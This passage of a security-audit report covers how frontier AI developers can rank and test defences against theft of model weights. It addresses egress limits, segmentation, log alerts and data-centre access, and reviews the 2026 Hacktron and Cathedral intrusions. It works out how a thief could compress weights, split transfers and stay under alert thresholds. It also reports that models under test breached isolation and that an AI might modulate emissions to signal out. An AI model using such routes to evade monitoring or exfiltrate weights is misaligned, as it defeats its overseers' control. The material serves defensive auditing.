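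An invented matrix shows the second problem. A yearly likelihood below 5 per cent scores 1, and one from 5 to 20 per cent scores 2. A loss of $100 million to $1 billion scores 2, and anything larger scores 3. The team multiplies the two scores to rank each risk. Theft of the newest model has a 4 per cent likelihood and would cost $5 billion, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. Theft of an old checkpoint has a 6 per cent likelihood and would cost $150 million, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4 and comes first. But the expected yearly loss is $200 million for the newest model and $9 million for the checkpoint, which is about 22 times smaller.

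Errors like this are most common when likely events do little harm and unlikely ones do a lot. Cox found that a risk matrix could then be "worse than useless", giving worse results than choosing at random. This pattern is quite common, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument. The pattern probably holds for frontier developers, which lose laptops far more often than they face a top-priority state operation.

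Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75 per cent of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, so in practice a team may be using only two of the five points. It also cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people interpreted verbal descriptions of likelihood very differently, even after receiving guidelines. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, examined 30 papers that recommended and demonstrated risk matrices. It found that users could correct some of the matrices' flaws but that others seemed harder to correct.

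A matrix can still separate urgent cases from trivial ones, even if it cannot order the cases in between, as long as it meets a condition Cox calls weak consistency. Eight to Late explains that this condition requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Defenders of matrices reply that Cox's example used badly defined categories, and that careful definitions would remove some of the ambiguity. That defence is weaker, because careful definitions wouldn't have helped with the two thefts above, where every category had exact limits.

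Cox asked that matrices be used with caution and with a careful explanation of the judgements inside them. A team's percentages may be no better than its colour ratings. But if someone on the team is willing to say "about 4 per cent", converting that into "low" only loses information. A matrix seems fine for a first sorting of 40 paths, but a bad way to choose between the last six areas.

### Crown jewels and attack graphs

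Crown-jewel analysis means ranking assets by how much harm their loss would cause, then protecting whatever leads to the most valuable ones. It suits weights well because they are valuable, few in number and easy to identify. It also gives a team a reason to ignore unrelated systems, such as the canteen's payment system. However, it doesn't rank the paths to those assets. A forgotten test server would come near the bottom of any list of valuable machines, even if an attacker could use it to reach the weights.

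The method also works less well for research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that companies may not be able to rely on protecting a few of their most valuable assets. Their experts rated human intelligence and weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An audit that covers research ideas as well as weights would therefore have to rank routes through people much higher.

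An attack graph shows how paths connect. Each point is something an attacker might control, such as a login or a machine, and each line is a step from one to the next. NIST considers it more useful to study how weaknesses combine than to study each one alone, because an attacker can reach some weaknesses only after using others.

In one path through the example developer's graph, the attacker steals a contractor's login (20 per cent likely in a year), uses it to take over an administrator's account (50 per cent) and copies the weights out without being stopped (30 per cent). All three steps have to succeed, so the chance in a year is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. Each figure has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, because a group skilled enough to take over an administrator's account is probably good at hiding a transfer too.

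Halving any one of these figures would halve the risk from this path. But the administrator's account is also a step on other paths, so halving its figure would reduce the total risk more than halving the figure for the first step. A graph shows which steps are shared between paths, while a list of scores does not.

An attack graph takes a lot of work. Five stages with ten options each give 100,000 paths, and although software can count them, someone still has to supply the odds. The graph goes out of date whenever an engineer opens a new connection, and it leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) nevertheless favours the closely related attack tree as a quantitative replacement for matrices. For a first audit, a hand-drawn graph of the paths around the choke points is probably enough.

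### RAND's estimates by class of attacker

RAND estimated how feasible each of 38 attack vectors is for each of five classes of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives the scores most relevant to the example developer.

| Attack vector | OC1: amateur | OC2: lone professional | OC3: gang or insider | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
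|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong settings or badly applied policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Code and infrastructure built into the company's own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
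| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The scores help an auditor fit the audit to the expected attacker. Eavesdropping scores 2 for a gang or insider and 4 for a standard state operation, so it deserves more of the budget at a company aiming for SL4. RAND used the scores similarly, generally placing a safeguard at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching vector.

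RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even as one part of a longer operation, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of losing the weights. Each score also describes a single operation. If ten groups try independently, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. Multiplying the scores along a chain of attacks would count the earlier obstacles twice, because RAND's estimates already allow for the attacker's ability to carry out the attacks that have to come first.

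RAND also assumed an average technology company with the basic protection of SL1. The assessments Daily Sabah reported put OpenAI and Anthropic well above that, so many of the scores are presumably too high for them. Other considerations suggest that the scores are too low. RAND thought it prudent to assume it had underestimated the threat, since states probably have methods that nobody outside has seen. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors, including social engineering, as likely to change very rapidly.

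The result is what RAND describes as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a calculated average. Most of the experts commented on a minority of the vectors and concentrated on scores they thought were wrong. They agreed fairly well about digital attacks but gave very varied answers on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. An auditor choosing between an office sweep and a review of contractors is therefore relying on the scores the experts agreed on least.

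Also, for a top-priority state operation, 20 of the 38 vectors get the maximum score of 5, so auditors cannot use the scores to decide which of those 20 to check first.

### Scoring the controls instead

FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022) ranks safeguards rather than attack paths. It breaks each control in NIST's catalogue into smaller items. Experts then judge how well each item protects against, detects and helps respond to particular attacker actions. For the current edition of the catalogue, the team used 686 combinations from ATT&CK, a public list of intrusion techniques.

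Protection counts for 0.4 of an item's score, and detection and response for 0.3 each. The team multiplies the result by a "heat map" value for the attacker's action and adds up the products for all the actions. Suppose an item scores 3 for protection, 2 for detection and nothing for response against the theft of passwords, and that this action has a heat value of 5. The item earns (0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2) × 5 = 9 points for that action. (These scores are invented.)

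A control's total is the sum of the distinct values among its items. The items of AC-2, the account management control, have only two distinct values, 63.25 and 20.63, so its total is 83.88. An organisation can then set a threshold and assess only the controls whose totals are above it.

FedRAMP's scores would be useful to an auditor who has no time to test every SL3 control, since those controls come from the same catalogue as the scored ones. Several agencies contributed to the scoring, and the reasoning is documented. But the method measures how useful a control is in general, and an auditor wants to know how weak it is at the company being audited. The heat map describes threats to government systems, not the theft of a model. ATT&CK mostly lists what intruders do to computers, so a search for hidden microphones would score low however valuable it was. The scores look more helpful for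 choosing which controls to test within an area than for choosing the areas.

### The example developer's six areas

None of these methods accounts for how long a check takes, which can change the order a lot. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Respondents ranked a national deterrence strategy first for importance and a shared hub of security resources first for cost-effectiveness. Better sharing of incident information was second on one list and sixth on the other.

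An audit mostly uses skilled people's time, measured here in days. The example developer's team estimates three things for each area, and all the numbers are invented: the days an audit would need, the chance of a successful theft through that area in the next year, and the share of that chance an audit would remove if the company fixed what it found. Multiplying the chance of theft by the share removed gives the reduction in risk in percentage points, and dividing that by the days gives the reduction per day of work.

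| Area | Audit days | Yearly chance of theft | Share removed | Points removed | Points per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to weight storage | 15 | 6% | 50% | 3.0 | 0.200 |
| Outbound network rules | 20 | 5% | 60% | 3.0 | 0.150 |
| Outside evaluators and contractors | 10 | 3% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.150 |
| Software build pipeline | 22 | 4% | 30% | 1.2 | 0.055 |
| Office sweeps | 8 | 1% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.050 |
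| Data-centre access | 25 | 2% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.040 |

A full audit would take 100 days, but the team has 45, which is exactly enough for the first three areas. The build pipeline is more dangerous than the contractors (4 per cent against 3), but auditing it would take more than twice as long and remove a smaller share of the danger.

To find the total chance of theft, the team works out the chance that nothing goes wrong. If the areas are independent, that is the chance of no theft through each area, all multiplied together:

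0.94 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.807

The chance of at least one theft is therefore 19.3 per cent. After the audit and the fixes, the first three chances fall to 3, 2 and 1.5 per cent:

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.985 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.872

The first 45 days of work lower the total by 6.5 points, to 12.8 per cent. Auditing and fixing the remaining areas would take another 55 days and lower it by only 2.4 points more, to 10.4 per cent.

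The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because one capable attacker might succeed through several areas. If the dangers overlapped completely, the total would equal the largest single chance, and would fall from 6 per cent to 4, the figure for the untouched build pipeline. If no two thefts could happen in the same year, the total would be the sum of the chances, and would fall from 21 per cent to 13.5. The team should report this range along with the 12.8 per cent.

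The table is also limited to theft. For sabotage of a training run, the build pipeline might well rank first, since someone who controls it can change the training code. The company needs separate estimates for sabotage and for unauthorised use of its chips.

### Changing one estimate

Suppose a supplier reports an intrusion, and the team raises its estimate of the yearly chance of theft through the build pipeline from 4 to 12 per cent. An audit would cut that chance by 30 per cent, or 3.6 percentage points. Over the audit's 22 days, that is 0.164 points per day, which moves the pipeline from fourth place to second.

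Within the 45 days available, following the new order gives a very slightly worse plan than the original. Administrator access and the pipeline take 37 days, and the remaining eight are enough only for the office sweeps. That plan would reduce the total from 26.0 to 20.2 per cent, while the original three areas would reduce it to 20.1. With 47 days, the team could audit administrator access, the pipeline and the contractors, and reduce the total to 19.3 per cent, so the team should ask for two more days.

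The pipeline ranks above the contractors and the outbound rules if its yearly chance is more than 11 per cent. Nobody can defend the original estimate of 4 per cent with much confidence, but the team only has to judge whether 11 per cent is believable. If it is, the team should spend a day or two learning more about the pipeline before finalising the plan.

Choke points can also change the order. The table treats the six areas as separate routes, but most stolen copies would have to leave through the outbound network. If better outbound rules also stopped a fifth of the thefts counted under administrators, contractors and the pipeline, whose chances add up to 13 per cent in the original table, the outbound audit would remove another 2.6 points. It would then remove 5.6 points in 20 days, or 0.28 a day, and move into first place. A team that has drawn even a rough attack graph is more likely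 to notice such a shared route.

### Why totals can mislead

Security scores often add up or average the results from different areas, but an attacker needs only one way in. For example, one company might score 9 out of 10 in five areas and 2 in a sixth, a total of 47, while another scores 7 in all six, a total of 42. Suppose a 9 means a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft, a 7 means 3 per cent and a 2 means 30 per cent. If the areas are independent, the first company has a 33 per cent chance of a theft each year despite its higher total, and the second has a 17 per cent chance.

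FedRAMP's own example shows how a combined score can hide a weak control. The capability "manage trust for persons granted access" scores 84 per cent, roughly the average of 73 for account management, 80 for separation of duties and 100 for least privilege (giving people only the access they need). A former employee whose account still works could exploit the gap in account management, however high the other two scores were.

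Averages are also wrong within a single path, for the opposite reason. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so one very well-defended step can make up for weak ones. If the attacker's chances of success at three steps are 90, 90 and 1 per cent, the chance of completing the path is 0.8 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance at each step, it is 2.7 per cent, even though the steps are much harder on average.

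An auditor who has to report a score should show the weakest area beside it. She should also treat the figures for unaudited areas as likely to rise, since NIST notes that sophisticated attackers tend to switch to the easiest way in.

### A quick look everywhere or a deep look at a few areas

The 45-day plan leaves out three of the six areas on the basis of guesses. An auditor could instead begin by spending a day in each area. That is enough time to find out who is responsible for it, when anyone last checked it, and whether anything is plainly wrong, such as a shared administrator password or a copy of the weights that nobody can explain.

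Those six days leave 39 for deep audits. Auditing administrator access and the outbound rules takes 35, so the contractor audit no longer fits. By the original table, dropping it gives up 1.5 points of risk reduction. In return, the company gets a one-day look at each of the four areas that have no deep audit, which have a combined chance of theft of about 10 per cent. The quick looks make up for the lost 1.5 points if they lead to fixes that remove 15 per cent of that chance. The company can spend the four spare days on whatever looked worst.

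A 15 per cent reduction seems realistic at a company that has never had such an audit, because serious faults are often easy to see there. It is less realistic at a company that examined all six areas last year and fixed the obvious problems. The remaining faults will be subtle, a day in each area will probably miss them, and a clean result may give the board a false sense of safety. That company should go straight to the deep audits, unless it has since opened a new data centre or moved its weights.

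## Testing network access and segmentation

Segmentation means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the others. An intruder who takes over a recruiter's laptop should then be unable to connect to weight storage.

The example developer's plan allows 20 days for outbound network rules. The auditor spends the first four days checking the network diagram against the real network, since the diagram may omit forgotten connections. She then spends five days on traffic leaving the company, five on the borders between segments, three on how programs identify themselves to each other and three on the logs.

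Test environments belong in the audit because, in 2026, models under test reached other organisations' systems after isolation failed or was misconfigured. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the OECD incident monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describe these incidents. Test environments also change often. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that employees often modified internal testing tools without always checking the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews those tools regularly.

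### Comparing the diagram with the real network

The auditor collects firewall and cloud account settings, and records of which machines exchanged traffic over the past month. The settings show connections that are possible but unused, while the traffic records show connections through equipment that nobody listed.

Suppose the example developer's diagram has 12 segments and 31 permitted one-way connections between them, but the traffic records show 36. Four of the extra five are left over from old projects. The fifth is used by a backup program that copies files from the training cluster to an office server every Sunday, so that server probably holds some forgotten checkpoints.

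The auditor can accept the network diagram once every connection in the settings and traffic records is either on it or has an owner who can explain it. Someone other than the diagram's author should extract the records. The diagram may still be incomplete, because a month of traffic records can miss a quarterly job, and a segment whose equipment sends no records looks the same as one with no traffic. To check that each segment's traffic is being recorded, an engineer can send a small amount of known traffic through it while the auditor looks for that traffic in the records.

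Some connections never cross the developer's network, so its firewalls don't record them. For example, a sales program on one supplier's servers may read staff calendars on another's. The auditor has to look for these connections in the administration pages of the developer's email, chat and code accounts, which list the outside services that staff have connected and what each is allowed to do.

AI can speed up the search for unintended connections between systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI uses models to look for such connections between its own systems, along with other weaknesses. A model can read far more settings than an auditor can in four days, but it will miss a segment that is absent from the settings it receives.

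### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Under a default-deny rule, a firewall blocks every outbound connection unless someone has approved the destination. Some companies do the opposite and allow every destination except those on a list of known bad ones, so a thief can send stolen weights to any destination not yet on the list.

The auditor first reads the firewall's rules to confirm that the last one blocks all traffic the earlier rules don't allow. She then sets up a server outside the company, at an address that nobody at the company has used before. An engineer tries to reach it from a training machine, a weight-storage machine and a test environment. All three attempts should fail.

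Testing with a well-known file-sharing site would be a mistake, because a blocklist might stop the attempt even if the firewall allows almost everything else. A broken connection would also make the attempt fail, so the engineer should first check that the same machine can reach an approved destination. Many firewalls have separate rules for the older and newer systems of internet addresses (IPv4 and IPv6), so the engineer should try both.

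The exceptions usually need more attention than the rule. Suppose the example developer's firewall has 140 approved destinations, of which 23 have no known owner. Another nine cover all the addresses of a large cloud provider, where anyone can rent storage in a few minutes, so a thief could use those nine approvals almost as easily as an open connection.

An exception can also lead to an internal service that has its own internet access, such as the server that downloads software for the training cluster. OpenAI says it has built its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. An auditor can test for this by trying again to reach her outside server, this time from each supporting service.

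The evidence is good enough when the new address is unreachable from every kind of machine, the approved destination is reachable from the same machines, and each exception has an owner and a reason. If the auditor tested only some kinds of machine, her report should name the rest.

### Limiting the speed of outbound traffic

Speed limits can apply even to approved outbound traffic, so that copying out a model's weights takes longer. Sending 2 terabytes of weights takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

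| Speed limit | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Compressed copy, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The limit gives the security team time to react. If the team needs three days to notice a theft and cut it off, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second would have 324 gigabytes by then, about a sixth of the full copy. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief would have finished on the first day.

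A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, though it lowers the model's quality somewhat. If the company has ten exits, each with its own limit of 10 megabits per second, the thief can split the compressed copy across all of them and finish in about 11 hours. The company therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each exit.

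A thief might use only a tenth of the allowance, to avoid attention. The compressed copy would then take 46 days to transfer. That is still fast enough to be worthwhile if American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates.

Speed limits are almost useless for protecting research ideas, because someone could send out 50 megabytes of documents in 40 seconds at 10 megabits per second. They also do little against sabotage, since the commands that alter a training run are tiny, and they don't stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building.

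Machines that answer customers have to send data out all day, but text is small. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens per second before network overhead, so one serving cluster might manage with a fairly low limit. The company's total outbound traffic is not very informative, because if the example developer's service produces a trillion tokens a day, it sends out about 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights. The auditor should ask for limits on each cluster and a regular comparison between the data each one sends and the answers customers requested.

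A thief might try to smuggle out weights by disguising them as model outputs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company says the prototype is meant to assure the integrity of its models' outputs, but it could in principle also expose disguised data.

To test a limit on outbound bandwidth, an engineer times the transfer of a large file from the cluster to an approved destination. The file should contain random data, which network equipment cannot compress. The engineer should not use real weights for this test. If the limit is 10 megabits per second, a 10-gigabyte file should take at least 2.2 hours. Sending from one machine can give a false pass if the limit applies to each connection separately, so the engineer should repeat the test from several machines at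 once.

### Testing the borders between segments

With 12 segments, there are 132 possible one-way connections (12 × 11). The example developer's diagram permits 31, so the other 101 should fail. A program can try them all in about an hour, and the auditor spends most of her five days finding out why some of the 101 succeeded.

An engineer should run the program from machines that staff already use, because a machine built for the audit may lack the old software and extra permissions that make a real one dangerous. The engineer should also test connections in both directions, since a firewall may stop the office network from contacting the training cluster but let the cluster contact the office network.

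The most common mistake is probably counting a login page as a pass. If an office laptop can display the login page of the weight-storage system, the border has failed, and only a password protects the weights. An auditor can also easily mistake a switched-off machine for a blocked one, so she should confirm that each target answers a machine in its own segment before she records that the border blocked the connection. For this step, she needs a result for every forbidden connection and a list of the kinds of traffic the program tried, because a firewall may block one kind and allow another.

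Permitted connections need a different test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices that network location alone is not adequate protection. It says companies should also check the user and the device, and require an extra safeguard, such as a physical security key, for entry to the most sensitive zones. An engineer can test these controls by trying a permitted connection without the key and then from an unregistered laptop, both of which should fail.

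These results go out of date when engineers change the network. OpenAI is investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously run simulated attacks on the borders. At a company with such a system, an auditor could spend less time on her own tests and more on reviewing the system's records. She should also open a forbidden connection in a harmless place to see whether the system detects it.

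### Checking how services prove their identity

Most traffic inside a developer's network passes between programs. A program often proves its identity with a token, a string of characters that grants temporary access. A well-designed token works for one service, allows only a few actions and expires soon. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to avoid credentials that never change.

The auditor begins with the services that can read weights or start jobs on the cluster. For each one, she asks which tokens it accepts and who issues them. The company then creates a dummy account with a token for a minor service, such as the staff canteen's ordering page. An engineer presents that token to the important service, which should refuse it.

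Before testing whether a service refuses a token, the engineer should show that the token works on the service it was meant for, because any service should refuse an expired token. Some programs check the identity of callers from the internet but accept any request from the internal network, so a test from outside can pass even though an intruder inside needs no token. For each important service, the auditor should therefore have a record of a refusal from inside the network and of the setting that caused it. The later review of accounts covers whether particular employees need access.

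### Checking that the logs would show a large transfer

In the last step, the engineer sends another large file of random data out of the training cluster, this time without warning the people who monitor the network. One senior manager knows about the test and can stop any costly reaction. The auditor notes when the transfer appears in the logs, when an alert goes off and when someone blocks the connection.

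Suppose the transfer appears in the example developer's logs within minutes and triggers an alert after six hours, but the analyst on duty acts only after 15 hours. An auditor who checked only the logs would have recorded a pass. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief would have copied the whole model before the alert, while at 10 megabits per second the thief would have had about 3 per cent of it when the analyst acted.

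A single large transfer is the easiest kind to notice. If the alert goes off at 100 gigabytes per machine per day, a thief who sends 99 gigabytes a day can take all 2 terabytes in about three weeks without triggering it. The engineer should therefore also send a series of smaller files, and the company should add up traffic to each destination over weeks. The company must keep its logs long enough to do this, because if it deletes them after 30 days, it can never see the whole of a 46-day transfer.

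The auditor also needs to know who can delete the logs, because an administrator who can read the weights should not be able to erase the record of copying them. Logs from a separate system, together with a timed response to both the large and small transfers, would be sufficient evidence. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. These records would make an auditor's work easier, but they would also be very useful to an intruder.

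### The Hacktron and Cathedral intrusions

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron got from OpenAI's public community forum to its main internal code repository in less than 72 hours. The forum runs on another company's software. The researchers were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. They used Anthropic's Claude models, and one of them, Mohan Pedhapati, estimated in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the work would have taken him two to three months without Claude.

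They gained access to some forum users' accounts on ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, including those of OpenAI employees. They said they could have continued into the email and Slack accounts those users had connected. In the repository, they could read files and propose changes. Plumb (2026) writes in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that they proposed one harmless change and stopped before reading the source code. But Inc. Russia, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's review found a limited number of reads of code and information about the repository. OpenAI did not accept the proposed change.

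OpenAI said the repository does not contain model weights and much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict controls. It also told CBS News that it had narrowed the permissions of the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected ones. That fix suggests an auditor would have caught the weakness by presenting a forum token to ChatGPT or to the repository, since both would have accepted it.

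Plumb draws attention to the code repository. Keeping most code in one place makes it easier for people and coding agents to work across projects, but it does not separate the projects. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. An auditor should record separately who can read each project, propose changes and approve them, because read access is enough to steal ideas, while sabotage also requires getting a change approved or bypassing approval.

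The second company, Cathedral Systems, reported its intrusion to Anthropic in early October 2026. Its researchers had failed to break into Anthropic's own software over several days, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They then deployed AI agents, which got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

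Anthropic said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners, as well as basic account records. It said Cathedral did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed their fixes, according to Inc. Russia, which cited The Washington Post. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the weaknesses.

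The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells security services, so an alarming report is good advertising. But Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post and said Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

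The suppliers' names are still secret, so it is harder to say which check would have worked. The best candidate is the list of connected outside services, followed by border tests that start from the sales and personnel systems. These tests should have shown how far someone could get by exploiting flaws in the suppliers' software, though they would not have found the flaws themselves. The log test is also relevant, because Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, yet the agents still had time to reach salaries and transcripts.

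An audit that checked only outbound firewall rules would probably have missed both weaknesses. The example developer's auditor was right to spend 11 of her 20 days on borders, identity and logs.

Hacktron stopped voluntarily, Cathedral says it limited its access, and neither is known to have tried to reach the weights. Infobae is therefore too generous when it argues that the intruders ran into the strong wall that AI companies have built around their models. The two cases provide little evidence of whether those defences would have held, but they do show that research ideas were exposed. RAND notes that such ideas are spread throughout a company, and Slack is one of the places where they collect.

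### Four network designs

Auditors will find four main designs, which many companies combine. Ordinary segmentation puts firewalls between parts of the network. A restricted cluster adds tighter rules around the weights. Researchers work on it through a remote session, only approved software can enter, and files leave by one reviewed route. With confidential computing, the chip protects weights even from the machine's administrators while computing with them. An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet or to the company's other networks.

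| Design | Security gained | What remains open | Research time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary segmentation | An office break-in does not lead straight to the weights | Legitimate accounts inside the segment, and wrong settings | Little after the set-up |
| Restricted cluster | Even staff can take data out only by the reviewed route | The administrators, the reviewers and the approved software | Some every day, through waits for approval |
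| Confidential computing | Administrators and intruders on the machine cannot simply read its memory | Approved software that leaks data, and flaws in the chip | Mostly engineers' time to adapt software |
| Isolated network | Remote attackers have no direct route in or out | People, portable drives, updates and tampered hardware | Probably the most |

Reliable figures for lost research time are hard to find, so a company must estimate its own. Suppose the example developer has 300 researchers, and each loses 20 minutes a day to working on a restricted cluster. Over 220 working days, they lose 22,000 hours, or about 11 working years. If each researcher lost two hours a day to working on an isolated network, the total would be 66 working years. Cutting the wait for approval from an hour to five minutes might save more research time than any change to the firewalls.

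OpenAI's experience after July 2026 gives a rough sense of the expense and delay involved. It paused some work while it added isolation and monitoring, and described significant cost and delays to frontier research. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, was still on hold. But OpenAI was also working on the models' behaviour during this time, so network changes explain only part of the delay.

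The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important way to improve AI security. It works best as an addition to a restricted cluster, because even if a chip protects its memory perfectly, an approved program can still use it to send the weights out. The auditor should check which programs the chip will unlock the weights for and who can add to that list.

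### Whether isolated networks are practical

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. Research is hard to isolate because engineers constantly install new software, large datasets have to come in, and hundreds of people need to see results. Isolation might also slow a developer enough that it loses its lead to a competitor with weaker security.

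Others are designing for isolation anyway. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running finished models. The design divides each site into strictly separate parts, with mathematically checked rules for exchanges between them, and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Thiergart and colleagues do not dismiss the cost to research, and want their SL5 standard for data centres to take productivity into account.

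By October, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and was running work in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It had also studied which systems would take longest to change, and planned to deploy inference systems, which run finished models, in isolated environments soon.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because running a finished model is much easier to isolate than developing a new one. The model is transferred in once, and afterwards only requests and answers need to cross the network boundary. Anthropic's plans suggest that isolated inference is realistic within two years, at least for some uses. Its scepticism about isolating everyday research still seems justified, since neither RAND's design nor Anthropic's announcement shows that hundreds of researchers could work this way without losing a lot of time. A sensible compromise would be to isolate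 stored weights and some inference first, and keep research on restricted clusters.

An auditor should check any claim that a network is isolated. She can look for connections that companies tend to forget, such as a supplier's remote maintenance link, the system that reports temperatures and faults, or the route by which software updates arrive. If answers go out to customers, that connection is an exit and needs the same speed and log tests as any other. Anthropic said its prototype work had not focused on the corresponding physical controls. Without them, someone who can reach the equipment could plug in a cable.

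## Inspecting data centres and hardware

Data-centre access came last in the example developer's ranking for theft, but it might well rank higher for sabotage. It also matters more to a company that expects strong attackers, since RAND thinks gangs and states are much more likely than a lone professional to get physical access.

### What someone in the room can do

Someone standing beside a server can bypass the firewalls and limits on network transfer speed by copying the weights to an external drive. The inspector should check whether staff have disabled the ports for such drives on machines that hold weights, and whether connecting a drive anyway triggers an alert.

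Most servers have a management port, a separate connection for restarting or repairing a machine whose main software has failed. Someone using it may not need the machine's usual login. The inspector needs to know which of these ports are connected, where the cables lead and who has the passwords. Engineers can easily leave these connections off the network diagram.

A visitor can also swap a part for an altered one that keeps working after the visitor leaves. Running machines give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, and sensitive equipment nearby can sometimes recover information from either. Thiergart and colleagues treat these signals as a way for states to steal information, and add that an advanced AI model might vary them deliberately to send messages out. Measuring the signals takes specialists, and an inspector at a company aiming for SL3 can reasonably record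 them as unchecked.

Confidential computing protects less against a visitor to the data centre than against a remote intruder. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to withstand physical attacks. Memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depends on the server's main processor.

To assess the risk of sabotage, the inspector should also ask who can log in to the cooling and power controls, including the companies that installed them. AI chips need constant cooling, and cooling controls can be attacked. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes an October 2026 attack on the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to throw away stock.

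### From the fence to the rack

The inspector walks round the building before she reads any documents. She notes every way in, including the loading bay, the roof and the door smokers use. Then she asks for the list of working badges and compares it with the staff who left that year. At the example developer, she would first look for the eleven former staff whose keys still worked on the cluster.

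The inspector checks the entry log against the camera recordings in both directions. She picks 40 log entries and looks for each person on the recordings, which shows whether people use their own badges. Then she picks 40 people from the recordings and looks for them in the log. This second check finds people who followed a colleague through an open door and so have no log entry. Some sites prevent such entry with a mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. With a senior manager's agreement, the inspector can also hold a door open and time how long the guards take to arrive.

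In a colocation data centre, several customers share a building, usually with wire cages separating their racks. Colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to Drudge Retort's *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*. An American company could be training a model inches from a Chinese tenant's equipment. The inspector checks that the cage continues above the ceiling tiles and below the raised floor, that each rack locks, and that someone can account for every key.

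Short-term contractors often do the routine repairs in data centres, so escorts matter. The inspector picks 20 repair jobs and asks for the technician's name, the escort's name, the times, and the parts that went in and came out. She also interviews an escort, because one who spends the visit looking at his phone will produce the same paperwork as a careful one. She asks what he does if two technicians go to different aisles, and whether he could tell a memory module from a device that doesn't belong there.

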